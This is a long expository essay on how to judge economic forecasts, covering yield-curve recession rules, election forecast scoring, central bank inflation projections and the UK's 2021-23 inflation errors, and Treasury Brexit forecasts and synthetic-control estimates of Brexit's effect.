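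All of these models include the debt service ratio, and their recession probabilities ranged from zero to 65%. By the time Chinn and Ferrara published their 2026 paper, the outcome was known and they could see which model looked best. Borio and colleagues deserve credit for proposing the variable early, but the later success of one model adds little to that credit.

The reason given in 2019 also does not fit 2022 well. If inflation used to cause recessions, and the spread predicted that kind of recession well, the spread should have worked well when the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight the highest inflation in forty years.

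The evidence from other countries is mixed. Chen found that the debt service ratio improved forecasts in five of the eight countries and made them worse in France, Germany and Japan. Coin tosses would produce at least five improvements out of eight more than a third of the time. Chinn and Ferrara report that the ratio explains the false alarm in Germany too, whereas in Chen's models it raised the German probabilities substantially. Differences in the recession dates or the fitting period might explain the disagreement, but a result that depends on such choices is fragile. Chinn and Ferrara could test their model properly by fixing its coefficients and publishing a forecast every month, as the New York Fed does.

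### Judging forecasters only on disasters

After the 2007–09 financial crisis, newspapers praised the economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is a bad way to find good forecasters. If people check forecasts only after a disaster, someone who always predicts disaster will look best, so a careful forecaster has to choose between being accurate and being admired.

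They demonstrate the problem with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part. Both parts average zero, and the unpredictable part has twice the variance of the predictable part. One forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. A second always forecasts zero. A third, whom they call the extremist, knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it.

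| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. An outcome usually gets into the top 5% because its unpredictable part was large, so even the best possible forecast will be too low. The largest 5% of outcomes average about 2.1, and the best possible forecasts for them average about 0.7, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecasts for them are closer, at about 1.1 too high.

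Scoring recession forecasts only in months when a recession occurred gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate the risk. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of recession every month has a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.01 in recession months, while one who always gives the 12% base rate scores 0.77. Over all months, the first scores 0.71 and the second 0.11. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes this incentive. Forecasters gain a reputation when a disaster they predicted happens, and nobody checks the forecast when it doesn't.

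Judging the yield curve only on 2024 makes the opposite mistake, because choosing a period for its lack of a recession favours anyone who never predicts one. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened, which here means counting every inversion. Nine of the eleven inversions preceded the nine US recessions from 1960 to 2020, and the other two, in the 1960s and in 2022, were false alarms.

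This 82% is the rule's precision, the share of its alarms that were right. Its recall, the share of recessions it caught, is 100%. Looking only at the recessions tests a rule's recall but not its precision, and a rule that always predicted a recession would have perfect recall. In *Does Uncertainty Really Predict Recessions?*, Hathhorn, Jackson and Owyang (2026) plot precision against recall and find that adding measures of economic uncertainty to financial variables improves real-time recession forecasts.

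Even the 82% overstates the yield curve's record. According to Estrella, the broad literature on it began in the late 1980s, so the earlier recessions helped to suggest the rule and can't also test it. Recessions have followed four of the five inversions since then. *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve* dates one of those four inversions from May to early October 2019. The recession that followed began in February 2020 because of a virus that bond investors could not have foreseen in the summer of 2019. Without that case, the rule has been right three times out of four. That is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to distinguish a rule that works 90% of the time from one that works half the time.

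### How long it takes to rank election forecasters

Forecasters also give probabilities for US presidential elections, which, like recessions, are rare. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it would take to tell a skilled forecaster from a pundit who flips a coin. Their threshold was a 95% chance that the forecaster had named more winners than the pundit. They assumed that the forecaster has the same chance of naming the winner in every election, that the pundit's guesses are independent of the forecaster's, and that elections are independent of one another.

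| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had named three of the last four winners, an accuracy of 75%. After one election, a forecaster that accurate has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit (0.75 × 0.5), a 12.5% chance of being behind and a 50% chance of being tied.

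Comparing two good forecasters takes much longer. Suppose the favourite really has an 89% chance in every election, and one forecaster always says 89% while another says 85%. The first has the better Brier score only if favourites win more than 87% of the time, the midpoint between the forecasts. A rough formula for the number of elections needed is

n = 1.645² × 0.89 × 0.11 / (0.89 − 0.87)²

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that gives a 95% chance. This comes to about 660 elections. Grimmer and colleagues' exact calculation gives 647, or 2,588 years.

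Forecasters also predict the result in every state, which might seem to provide fifty times as much data. But when polls underestimate a candidate in one state, they usually do so in others. If a forecaster's successes and failures have a variance of σ² and a correlation of ρ between states, the variance of the measured accuracy over N states and T elections is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Adding more states shrinks only the first term. With 51 contests and a correlation of 0.3, one election provides about as much information as three independent contests.

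To see how this works with realistic correlations, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and simulated thousands of years of elections from it. It took 84 years to show that this perfect model was better than The Economist's using Brier scores for the states. More than 4,000 years were not enough to show it using the average error in electoral votes.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who worked on The Economist's forecasts, objects in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that counting winners discards most of the evidence, because forecasters also predict vote margins. Correctly predicting a landslide is stronger evidence for a model than correctly picking the winner of a near tie, but a tally of winners treats the two alike. Grimmer and colleagues replied that distinguishing an 85%-accurate forecaster from a coin flip would still take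 48 years. Their calculation still counts only winners, which is the method Gelman was questioning.

Their own data support the objection. FiveThirtyEight's errors in predicting the two parties' vote shares from 2008 to 2020 were 0.20, 0.70, 0.80 and 1.75 percentage points, for a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 1.0 point. Forecasting an exact tie every time would have given an RMSE of 2.4 points. FiveThirtyEight picked three of the four winners, and a coin-flipper would do at least as well nearly a third of the time. The vote-share errors give clearer evidence of skill from the same four elections, although the Diebold-Mariano ratio for the difference between FiveThirtyEight and the tie forecast is only about 1.7.

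Margins help less with forecasts based on the economy and the incumbent's record, which political scientists make weeks or months before the vote. For the eight elections from 1992 to 2020, the average of these forecasts had an RMSE of 2.6 points, compared with 2.7 for predicting a tie. The forecasts would probably look better if these elections included the 1984 landslide, as Gelman's examples do.

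Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight suggested comparing forecasts with those of a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time, a tougher benchmark than the coin-flipper. The pundit follows the same no-change rule that Christ compared with Klein's model, and so already predicts that Wyoming will vote Republican and Connecticut Democratic. Morris would find it more troubling for a forecast to lose to this pundit than to a coin.

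Gelman agrees with Grimmer and colleagues that there will never be enough elections to rank reasonable forecasters by accuracy alone, partly because the models and the conditions keep changing. Election results can still discredit extreme forecasts, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016. A 70% forecast would also have favored the wrong candidate, but its Brier score for that election would have been 0.49 instead of 0.98.

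## Inflation forecasts by central banks that act on them

A central bank has far more influence over inflation than an election forecaster has over who wins, because it sets interest rates partly to bring inflation to a target it has chosen. Its forecast depends on the policy it plans and also influences the policy it adopts.

The US Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' projections four times a year. The median projection for inflation two and three years ahead is almost always about 2%, the Fed's target. Steil and Schuster (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations conclude in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless* that these figures show where policymakers want inflation to go more than where it is likely to be.

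### Can anyone score the Fed's projections?

The projections come from the individual participants in the Fed's interest rate meetings. Bernanke (2024), a former Fed chair, notes in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* that they are not the committee's official view, which sometimes confuses the public. Each participant assumes that the Fed will follow the policy he or she thinks appropriate. A participant who believes this policy can return inflation to 2% within three years will project about 2% for the end of that period, whatever he or she thinks of wages or oil prices.

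These forecasts are therefore conditional on policy. To score one properly, an outsider would need to know which interest rates the policymaker assumed. The Fed publishes those too, as anonymous dots on a chart. In June 2026, however, the new chair, Kevin Warsh, did not submit an interest-rate projection (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*).

The projections can be scored as plain predictions, ignoring the condition. But if the projection is always 2%, its errors are the same as those of the rule "always forecast 2%". A small average error would show that the Fed had controlled inflation well or been lucky, and would provide no evidence about its model of the economy. Projections for the next year vary more, so their scores are more informative. Steil and Schuster say these projections have been less accurate than private forecasts.

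### The thermostat problem

Suppose a house's thermostat is set to 20°C and uses the weather forecast to adjust the heating. When a cold night would cool the rooms by 5 degrees, the heating adds 5 degrees, so the indoor temperature changes only when something unexpected happens, such as a child leaving a door open. An engineer who understands the house perfectly and someone who has only read the dial will both predict 20°C every hour, with equal accuracy. An analyst who compared fuel use with room temperature might conclude that the heating does nothing, because fuel use varies a lot and the temperature hardly changes.

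A central bank that responds to its own forecasts creates the same problem. Let x be the part of inflation that a good model can foresee and s the part that nobody can:

inflation = target + x + s − effect of policy

If policy offsets a share k of x, the share of the variation in inflation that the model can predict is

(1 − k)² var(x) / [(1 − k)² var(x) + var(s)]

Suppose x has a standard deviation of 2 points and s has one of 1 point. The model can predict 80% of the variation if policy does not respond, 50% if policy offsets half of x, and about 4% if it offsets nine-tenths, even though the forecaster understands the economy equally well in all three cases.

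### Testing the models that central banks use

Many central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. These describe households and firms that plan ahead in an economy subject to repeated random shocks, and solve for all prices and quantities together. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) tested a well-known DSGE model by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, which has seven data series, seven kinds of shock and 36 estimated parameters.

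Edge and Gürkaynak compared its forecasts with those of the Fed's staff, which the Fed keeps confidential for five years, and with those of a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR). A BVAR predicts each series from the recent past of all of them, using almost no economic theory. For each of the 104 staff forecasts from 1992 to 2004, they re-estimated both models on the data available on the date of that forecast.

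By the usual standard the DSGE model did well. Its RMSEs were lower than those of both rivals for growth and inflation, except for inflation at very short horizons, where the staff did better. Earlier researchers had taken results like this as support for such models. Edge and Gürkaynak then asked how good the best forecast was, by fitting

outcome = a + b × forecast + error

When forecasts are good, a is near 0, b is near 1 and the forecasts account for much of the variation in the outcome. The table gives the share of the variation they account for.

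| Outcome | Forecaster | Current quarter | Next quarter | Three quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | DSGE model | 13% | 0% | 2% |
| | BVAR | 17% | 3% | 4% |
| | Fed staff | 48% | 8% | 2% |
| GDP growth | DSGE model | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| | BVAR | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | Fed staff | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| Change in interest rate | DSGE model | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| | BVAR | 30% | 17% | 16% |
| | Fed staff | 96% | 50% | 3% |

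None of the three could predict much about inflation beyond the current quarter. Even these shares overstate their accuracy, because the fitted line corrects each forecaster's bias and exaggeration with hindsight. For the DSGE model's inflation forecasts three quarters ahead, b was about 0.2, so shrinking the predicted movements by about four-fifths would have made the forecasts more accurate. A constant forecast equal to the period's average inflation did about as well as all three and often better, although nobody could have known that average in advance. Six quarters ahead, the DSGE model's RMSE for inflation was about 0.9 points at an annual rate, which gives a 95% range about 3.6 points wide.

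Edge and Gürkaynak argue that this is not evidence against the model. Inflation was stable from 1992 to 2006 and behaved much like random noise around a constant. Sticky-price models like this one imply that inflation behaves this way when a central bank responds strongly to it. Christina and David Romer had found the Fed staff's inflation forecasts excellent, but they studied an earlier period, when inflation swung widely and there was more to predict.

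The poor record can't favour either the model or one in which inflation is just a constant plus noise, because both imply poor forecasts. Edge and Gürkaynak admit this, so they go too far in suggesting that the record could count in the first model's favour. The thermostat argument also explains poor forecasts of inflation better than poor forecasts of GDP growth, since a bank can hold inflation steady while growth remains partly predictable.

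If policy was offsetting the predictable part of inflation, interest rates should reflect that part. The table is consistent with this idea, since changes in interest rates were easier to predict one quarter ahead than inflation was. This is only weak support, because central banks usually change rates gradually, which makes the next change easier to predict whichever theory is true.

Smets and Wouters had built their model to explain a period that included these years, so the test was not truly out-of-sample. When Edge and Gürkaynak extended the comparison to early 2010, the model and the private forecasters all failed to predict the recession four quarters ahead. The model had no financial sector, and during the crisis it predicted deeply negative interest rates. Edge and Gürkaynak thought the real test for the next generation of models would be whether they could explain the first business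 cycle after their creation.

### How often a false model passes

A bad model can also pass a forecasting test. Patrick Minford, Yongdeng Xu and Peng Zhou measured how often this happens in a 2014 simulation. They used the Smets-Wouters model as the true model to generate many artificial histories of growth, inflation and interest rates. They then made false versions by raising or lowering every parameter by a fixed percentage, and tested each version's forecasts against those of a vector autoregression.

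The table shows how often the tests rejected each version. The tests were set to reject the true model 5% of the time. The last column is for indirect inference, which checks whether data simulated from a model behave like the actual data. It uses the whole sample and makes no forecasts.

| Error in the parameters | Forecasts 4 quarters ahead | Forecasts 8 quarters ahead | Indirect inference |
|---|---|---|---|
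| None (true model) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% | 9% | 5% | 52% |
| 7% | 23% | 7% | 99% |
| 10% | 36% | 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

The model still passed the four-quarter test nearly two-thirds of the time when every parameter was off by 10%. Even the true model did significantly better than the vector autoregression only 17% of the time.

Minford attributes this to how forecasters use such models. When a model's equations don't fit the latest data, the forecaster projects the gaps into the future. A false model leaves larger gaps, and projecting them forward partly corrects its mistakes.

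The exact percentages apply only to this model and this kind of error. Real models are more likely to leave something out, as the Smets-Wouters model left out banks, than to have every parameter wrong by 10%. Indirect inference also looks better in the simulation than it might in practice, because nobody had adjusted the false models to fit the data. A real modeller who knows the history can adjust a model to fit it, and the model then passes the test partly for that reason.

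### When people respond to the policy or the forecast

A model can also forecast well for years and then fail because policy changes. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that relationships in economic data depend on the policy in force when economists measured them, because people base their decisions on what they expect the authorities to do. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose a central bank targets 2% inflation but tolerates deviations, so that four-fifths of any gap remains a year later. With inflation at 6%, the equation that fits the data predicts 2 + 0.8 × 4, or 5.2%, for the next year. The bank then commits to closing such gaps within a year. Workers who believe it ask for smaller pay rises, and inflation falls to about 2%. The equation correctly described inflation under the old policy, but anyone who used it to judge the new one would have wrongly concluded that high inflation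 was bound to persist.

DSGE models are partly a response to the Lucas critique. They are built from features such as people's preferences and firms' costs, which modelers hope will stay the same when policy changes. Some parameters may change anyway. For example, the Smets-Wouters model assumes that a fixed share of firms can freely reset their prices each quarter, but that share may rise when inflation is high.

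People can also respond to the forecast itself. After a forecast of high inflation, the government may cut spending, which could prevent the inflation, or workers may demand higher pay, which could help cause it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that such responses don't necessarily make accurate public forecasts of social events impossible, although some writers had concluded that they did.

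Let R(P) be the inflation that results when the bank publishes a forecast of P. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Suppose inflation would be 5% without a forecast, and each point by which the forecast exceeds 2% leads the government to take half a point off inflation. Then

R(P) = 5 − 0.5(P − 2) = 6 − 0.5P

If the bank publishes 5%, inflation will be 3.5% and the forecast will be wrong. If it publishes 4%, inflation will be 4%.

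Such a forecast always exists if inflation has a lowest and a highest possible value and R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome. The outcome can't be below the lowest possible forecast or above the highest, so as the forecast rises from one to the other, the gap between outcome and forecast must be zero at some point.

If inflation does not vary continuously with the public forecast, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose the government freezes prices whenever the forecast is above 3%, and does nothing otherwise. If inflation is 2% with a freeze and 5% without one, no public forecast can be right.

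Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists, but to find it the forecaster has to know how people will react. An accurate forecast may also reveal little about the economy. Suppose that publishing a forecast of P percent produces inflation of R(P) = 0.2 + 0.9P percent. Only a forecast of 2% would be exactly right, but a forecast of 6% would produce inflation of 5.6%, an error of just 0.4 points. The bank would look accurate largely because people had believed it. The Fed's 2% projections may also come true partly because people believe them, since one purpose of publishing them is to keep the public expecting 2%.

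The Bank of England's forecasts can have the opposite problem, because they assume that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, even if the Bank's policymakers disagree. For example, markets might expect rates of 6%, and on that assumption the Bank might forecast inflation of 1% in three years. Readers may infer that the Bank thinks 6% is too high. If it then keeps rates lower and inflation comes out at 2%, the published forecast will have been one percentage point too low even though the Bank's analysis was right. Bernanke recommended that the Bank put less emphasis on this forecast and be very clear when it disagrees with the assumptions behind it.

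### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of the year and return to about 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. In July 2023 the Bank asked Bernanke to review its forecasting, and he reported in April 2024. The table gives his figures for the root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, of inflation forecasts made one year ahead.

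| Central bank | 2015–19 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |

Bernanke left the Fed out of the table because its timing conventions allow only one comparable forecast a year. The Bank of England was in the middle of the group, and he saw little reason to single it out for criticism. He thought global shocks explained most of the errors, since banks around the world had made similar ones.

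A shared mistake would also explain the similarity. Bernanke acknowledged this possibility, and later told a House of Commons committee that central banks had made a "collective mistake" in expecting firms to fix their supply chains quickly. Six banks that missed the same surge provide little more evidence than one, so comparing them can't show whether the errors came from bad luck or bad models.

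The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the Bank's forecasts with benchmarks over 2015 to 2025. One year ahead, the RMSE for inflation was 1.2 times the Bank's for an autoregression and 1.1 times for outside forecasters. Two and three years ahead, both were about equal to the Bank's. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the recent errors. As in Edge and Gürkaynak's test, forecasts that did as well as the alternatives could still be poor. The Bank's RMSE for inflation two years ahead rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 4.9 points in 2022–25.

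Probably no one could have forecast energy prices much better. Bernanke told the committee that market participants, with billions of dollars at stake, had not foreseen how long oil prices would stay high. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, agree that unpredictable shocks explain some of the failures, but they also blame the Bank for reacting slowly. They argue that when successive forecasts are too low by a growing amount, forecasters can use the errors to estimate the new trend. This is a practical response to structural breaks, which Hendry had earlier cited as a reason not to judge models by their forecasts. They published the method's results for 2021–24 after the episode, so the next surge in inflation will be a better test.

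### Re-running the forecast with the actual inputs

In *Learning from forecast errors*, Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) re-ran the August 2021 forecast to see how much of the error came from wrong inputs. They used COMPASS, the Bank's DSGE model, and entered the actual values of energy prices, world prices, interest rates, the exchange rate and government spending.

| Source of the error in late 2022 | Percentage points |
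|---|---|
| Energy prices | 3.9 |
| Wider global prices | 1.9 |
| Weaker pound | 0.4 |
| All other inputs, on balance | −0.5 |
| Total from inputs | 5.7 |
| Left unexplained | 2.5 |

On this account, wrong inputs explain about 70% of the largest error, and energy alone explains nearly half. The Bank's gas price assumption was especially far off, at 77% below the actual price for the third quarter of 2022.

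The calculation favours the 2021 forecast because Abiry and colleagues used the latest version of COMPASS rather than the 2021 equations. The Bank had improved that version's treatment of energy after seeing what happened in 2022. Part of the 5.7 points may therefore reflect what the Bank learned later, and the 2021 model might have explained less.

The Bank's report attributes most of the remaining error to higher world export prices. It estimates that they added nearly 1 percentage point under the Bank's standard assumptions, and perhaps 2 more because British prices responded faster and more strongly than usual. The estimate of 2 extra points may well be right, but it can't count as a success for the model because staff derived it from the same inflation figures they were trying to explain.

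For forecasts the Bank of England has made since August 2021, inflation two years ahead was on average nearly 2 percentage points higher than predicted, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. This time the Bank re-ran each forecast with the actual inputs, using the models it had when it made the forecast, and this removed little of the inflation error. After several of these forecasts, energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than predicted.

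The Bank's main explanation is that workers won higher pay to make up for higher prices, and firms then raised prices again to cover the pay. A model by Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, adapted to Britain by the Bank's staff, suggests that such effects added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The official reviews attribute most of the peak to events outside the model, but the slow fall afterwards points to a weakness in the Bank's understanding of wages and prices. The evidence comes from a single episode, and only five forecasts are old enough to score three years ahead.

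Markets had expected the Bank to raise its rate by 0.45 points, and it raised it by 5.15. Re-running a model with the actual rates treats the larger rise as an outside event, although the Bank raised rates because inflation was rising. Abiry and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the path removes this feedback from inflation to interest rates. The result also depends on how strongly the model assumes that interest rates affect inflation. If the assumed effect is too strong, the re-run will predict too little inflation, and staff may blame wages for an error that comes from this assumption. The Bank has since concluded that higher rates affected the economy faster than it had assumed, and that their peak effect on activity was smaller.

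Re-running a model with correct inputs doesn't answer the Lucas critique either, because people may have changed how they set wages and prices. It also only partly solves the thermostat problem. Given the actual weather and fuel use, a bad model of the house might predict 15° or 25°, so a re-run can show that the model is wrong. But a good model would predict 20°, which is no more accurate than using the dial setting as the forecast.

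A model that is given the actual path of wages will explain more of inflation than one that has to predict wages, so someone who wants to excuse a forecast can always move one more variable to the list of inputs. The Bank limited this by naming its inputs in advance. It has also published its forecast data and the code for its statistical tests, but that code doesn't include the re-runs. If the Bank released a working copy of its model with each forecast, outsiders could later re-run the forecast with the actual inputs and the original equations.

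## Brexit and trade agreements: forecasts of a policy's effect

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted by 51.9% to 48.1% to leave the European Union. Economists had already published short-run and long-run forecasts of the effects. The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, predicted a recession within months. Other studies, including an earlier one by the Treasury, estimated the eventual loss of GDP, and their average estimate was about 4%.

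Published figures showed within two years that the recession forecast was wrong. The long-run forecasts are harder to score because they compare Britain's economy with the one it would have had inside the EU. A randomised experiment would have a control group for this comparison, but a single country's departure from the EU does not.

### The recession the Treasury predicted

HM Treasury's *The immediate economic impact of leaving the EU* (2016) came out a month before the referendum. The Treasury averaged six measures of uncertainty, such as stock market volatility and consumers' fears of unemployment, into one index. It assumed that a vote to leave would raise the index by one standard deviation, almost to its peak in the recession of the early 1990s, and keep it there for two years. It used more than 25 years of data to estimate how much such a rise would reduce output. It then added falls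 in asset prices and the first effects of weaker trade, and put all of these effects into a model of the world economy. A "severe shock" scenario assumed a 50% larger rise in uncertainty.

The baseline was a March 2016 forecast by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal forecaster. This forecast assumed that the UK would stay in the EU. The table compares all three forecasts with the growth rates in DBnomics' *Gross Domestic Product*, a copy of the official series as it stood in 2018. The last quarter's figure comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

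| Quarterly growth (%) | Remain forecast | Shock | Severe shock | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Q3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2016 Q4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2017 Q1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2017 Q2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2017 Q3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 2017 Q4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 2018 Q1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2018 Q2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Growth over two years | 4.4 | 0.4 | −2.0 | 3.1 |
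| RMSE | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.78 | |

The remain forecast, which did not account for the vote, was the most accurate. It serves here as Friedman's naive forecast that a new policy will have no effect.

The Treasury did worse on jobs, predicting that after a vote to leave, unemployment would be up to 1.6 percentage points higher than after a vote to remain, with about 520,000 more people out of work. Unemployment instead fell from about 5% at the time of the vote to 4.0% in the three months to July 2018. If the vote had added 1.6 points, the rate without it would have been 2.4%. That is hard to believe, since the UK government's *Convergence Programme 2018-19* (2019) describes a rate of 3.9% as the lowest since 1975.

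Other parts of the forecast were more accurate. Mould (2026), in *10 years on, how accurate were the Treasury’s worst-case scenarios for Brexit?*, judges the predictions of a 12% fall in the pound and a jump in inflation very accurate. Mould also writes that growth was mostly faster than the remain forecast. In the 2018 data, growth was faster in only one quarter in eight, so the claim probably rests on later revisions to the data.

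Critics had attacked the recession forecast before the first quarter it covered was over. The economist Andrew Lilico pointed out that it was a recession only because of four quarterly falls of 0.1%, which are smaller than anyone can measure in GDP. If output had fallen by 0.2% in the first and last of those quarters and stayed flat in the two between, the loss would have been the same but there would have been no recession. *Making Astrology Look Respectable* objects that assuming a two-year shock with no policy response mechanically produces a slump. The Treasury's forecast did allow tax receipts to fall and welfare spending to rise automatically, but it assumed that the Bank of England's interest rate would stay fixed, and the Bank eased policy soon after the vote. This explains part of the error, though a quarter-point rate cut and some bond purchases seem far too small to explain an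 error of 2.7% of GDP.

A better defence is that the Treasury also forecast an effect, predicting that GDP two years after a vote to leave would be 3.6% lower than after a vote to remain. The New Statesman (2018) quotes the OBR's summary of studies that compared Britain with similar countries. These studies estimated that by mid-2018 the economy was 2% to 2.5% smaller than it would have been without a referendum. On those estimates the Treasury exaggerated the effect by roughly 40% to 80%, which is bad but not absurd. The studies also imply that output would otherwise have grown by about 5% in two years, more than the OBR had expected. Part of the growth that embarrassed the Treasury may therefore have come from a world economy that was stronger than forecast.

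Forecasters who wrote after the vote did much better. Full Fact's *How accurate have Brexit forecasts been since the referendum?* (2018) reports a comparison by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute. Before the vote, the average forecast was 6.5% growth from 2015 to 2018 if Britain stayed in the EU. After the vote, the average forecast fell to 4.4%, close to the actual growth of 4.9%. The post-vote forecasters still misjudged the timing. They expected a sharp slowdown in 2017 and a rebound in 2018, but growth slowed gradually.

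Patrick Minford, who supported leaving the EU and forecast a long-run gain from it, argued within months that the failure of the Treasury's short-run forecast also counted against its long-run one. The two forecasts were only loosely connected. The Treasury expected weaker trade to reduce GDP by 6.2% over 15 years under a negotiated trade deal. If that loss built up evenly, only 0.8 points would come in the first two years, so most of the 3.6% loss predicted for those years must have come from uncertainty, falling asset prices and businesses cutting back early. The absence of a recession is good evidence that the Treasury overestimated those immediate reactions, but it reveals little about how trade barriers affect an economy over 15 years, especially since Britain kept its old trading terms until the end of 2020.

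### A counterfactual made from other countries

*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to score the long-run forecasts. It estimates Brexit's effect twice, first by comparing the UK with other countries and then by comparing British firms with one another.

For the first they use synthetic control, a method that builds an artificial UK out of a weighted average of other countries:

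gap = UK output − (w₁ × output of country 1 + w₂ × output of country 2 + …)

A computer picks the weights that make the artificial UK best match the real UK's GDP per head from 2006 to early 2016, also using data such as each country's openness to trade and level of education. The researcher then keeps these weights fixed. If the artificial UK tracked the real one before the vote and the two diverge afterwards, the gap is the estimated effect of Brexit.

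Suppose the UK grew by 10% before the vote, country A by 12% and country B by 4%. An artificial UK weighted 75% to A and 25% to B would also have grown by 10%. If A grows by 16% and B by 8% after the vote, the artificial UK grows by 14%. If the real UK grows by 4%, it is about 10 percentage points behind.

The artificial UK is 61% United States, 11% Estonia, 10% Greece, 7% Italy and 4% Ireland, with small amounts of Latvia, Iceland and Hungary. This mix is unintuitive, and it makes the result depend heavily on the United States. If US output per head had grown by 5 percentage points less after 2016 for reasons unrelated to Brexit, the estimated loss would be about 3 points smaller. For business investment, the artificial UK combines the United States, Lithuania and Poland and gives a loss of 26%, while the other weighting methods give losses of around 15%.

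Because of this problem, Bloom and colleagues also weight up to 33 countries equally, by GDP, by trade with the UK, and by GDP divided by distance. These four weightings and the synthetic control give losses of GDP per head of between 6% and 10% by early 2025, averaging 8%. Weighting by GDP divided by distance, which favours large, nearby European economies, gives the smallest loss. The synthetic control and the equal weights give the largest.

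The UK did worse than the comparison group under all five methods. Bloom and colleagues also applied synthetic control to every other country in turn, as if each had held a surprise referendum in 2016, and the UK ranked last for GDP and investment. If nothing special had happened to the UK, its chance of ranking last would have been roughly 3%. This is good evidence that something held Britain back after 2016, but the test cannot show what.

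Brexit may also have damaged the comparison countries, since EU members now face barriers when they trade with Britain. That would make the true loss larger than the estimates.

### Exposed and unexposed firms

The second method, difference-in-differences, compares firms within the UK instead of using foreign countries. It compares changes in firms that Brexit should have hurt more, such as a manufacturer that sold half its output to France, with changes in firms it should have hurt less, such as a hairdresser in Leeds. If the manufacturer's investment growth fell from 5% a year to 2% while the hairdresser's fell from 3% to 2.5%, the estimate is −2.5 percentage points. Subtracting one change from the other removes anything that affected both firms equally.

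Bloom and colleagues did this with about 7,000 firms from the Decision Maker Panel, a business survey run by the Bank of England and two universities, and with company accounts. Their measure of exposure averages six things, each on a scale from 0 to 1: exports to the EU, imports from it, EU workers, EU regulation, EU directors and EU ownership. The equation is

growth = β × exposure × (1 after the vote, 0 before) + firm effect + year effect + error

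The firm effect absorbs each firm's usual growth rate, and the year effect absorbs whatever hit all firms that year. For investment, β is about −17. The average firm has an exposure of 0.1, so its investment grew 1.7 percentage points a year less than it would have with no exposure. Over seven years this adds up to a loss of about 12%. The same calculation gives losses of about 3% each for employment and productivity across the economy.

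To turn these into GDP, one can use the weights that Bloom and colleagues give to labour (0.63) and capital (0.37) when they calculate productivity. They estimate that weak investment left the capital stock about 2% lower, so

0.63 × 3 + 0.37 × 2 + 3 = 5.6

which is close to their published loss of 6%.

The method assumes that exposed firms would have kept their earlier lead in growth without Brexit. Before the vote, investment at firms with average exposure grew about 0.9 points a year faster than at firms with none. Afterwards it grew 0.7 points a year slower. More than half of the estimated effect on investment is therefore the loss of the earlier lead, and the rest is growth below that of unexposed firms. For employment, the lost lead is about two-thirds of the total. If the lead was temporary, perhaps because exporters were still recovering from the euro crisis, it would have faded anyway,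 and the estimate would wrongly include its loss as an effect of Brexit.

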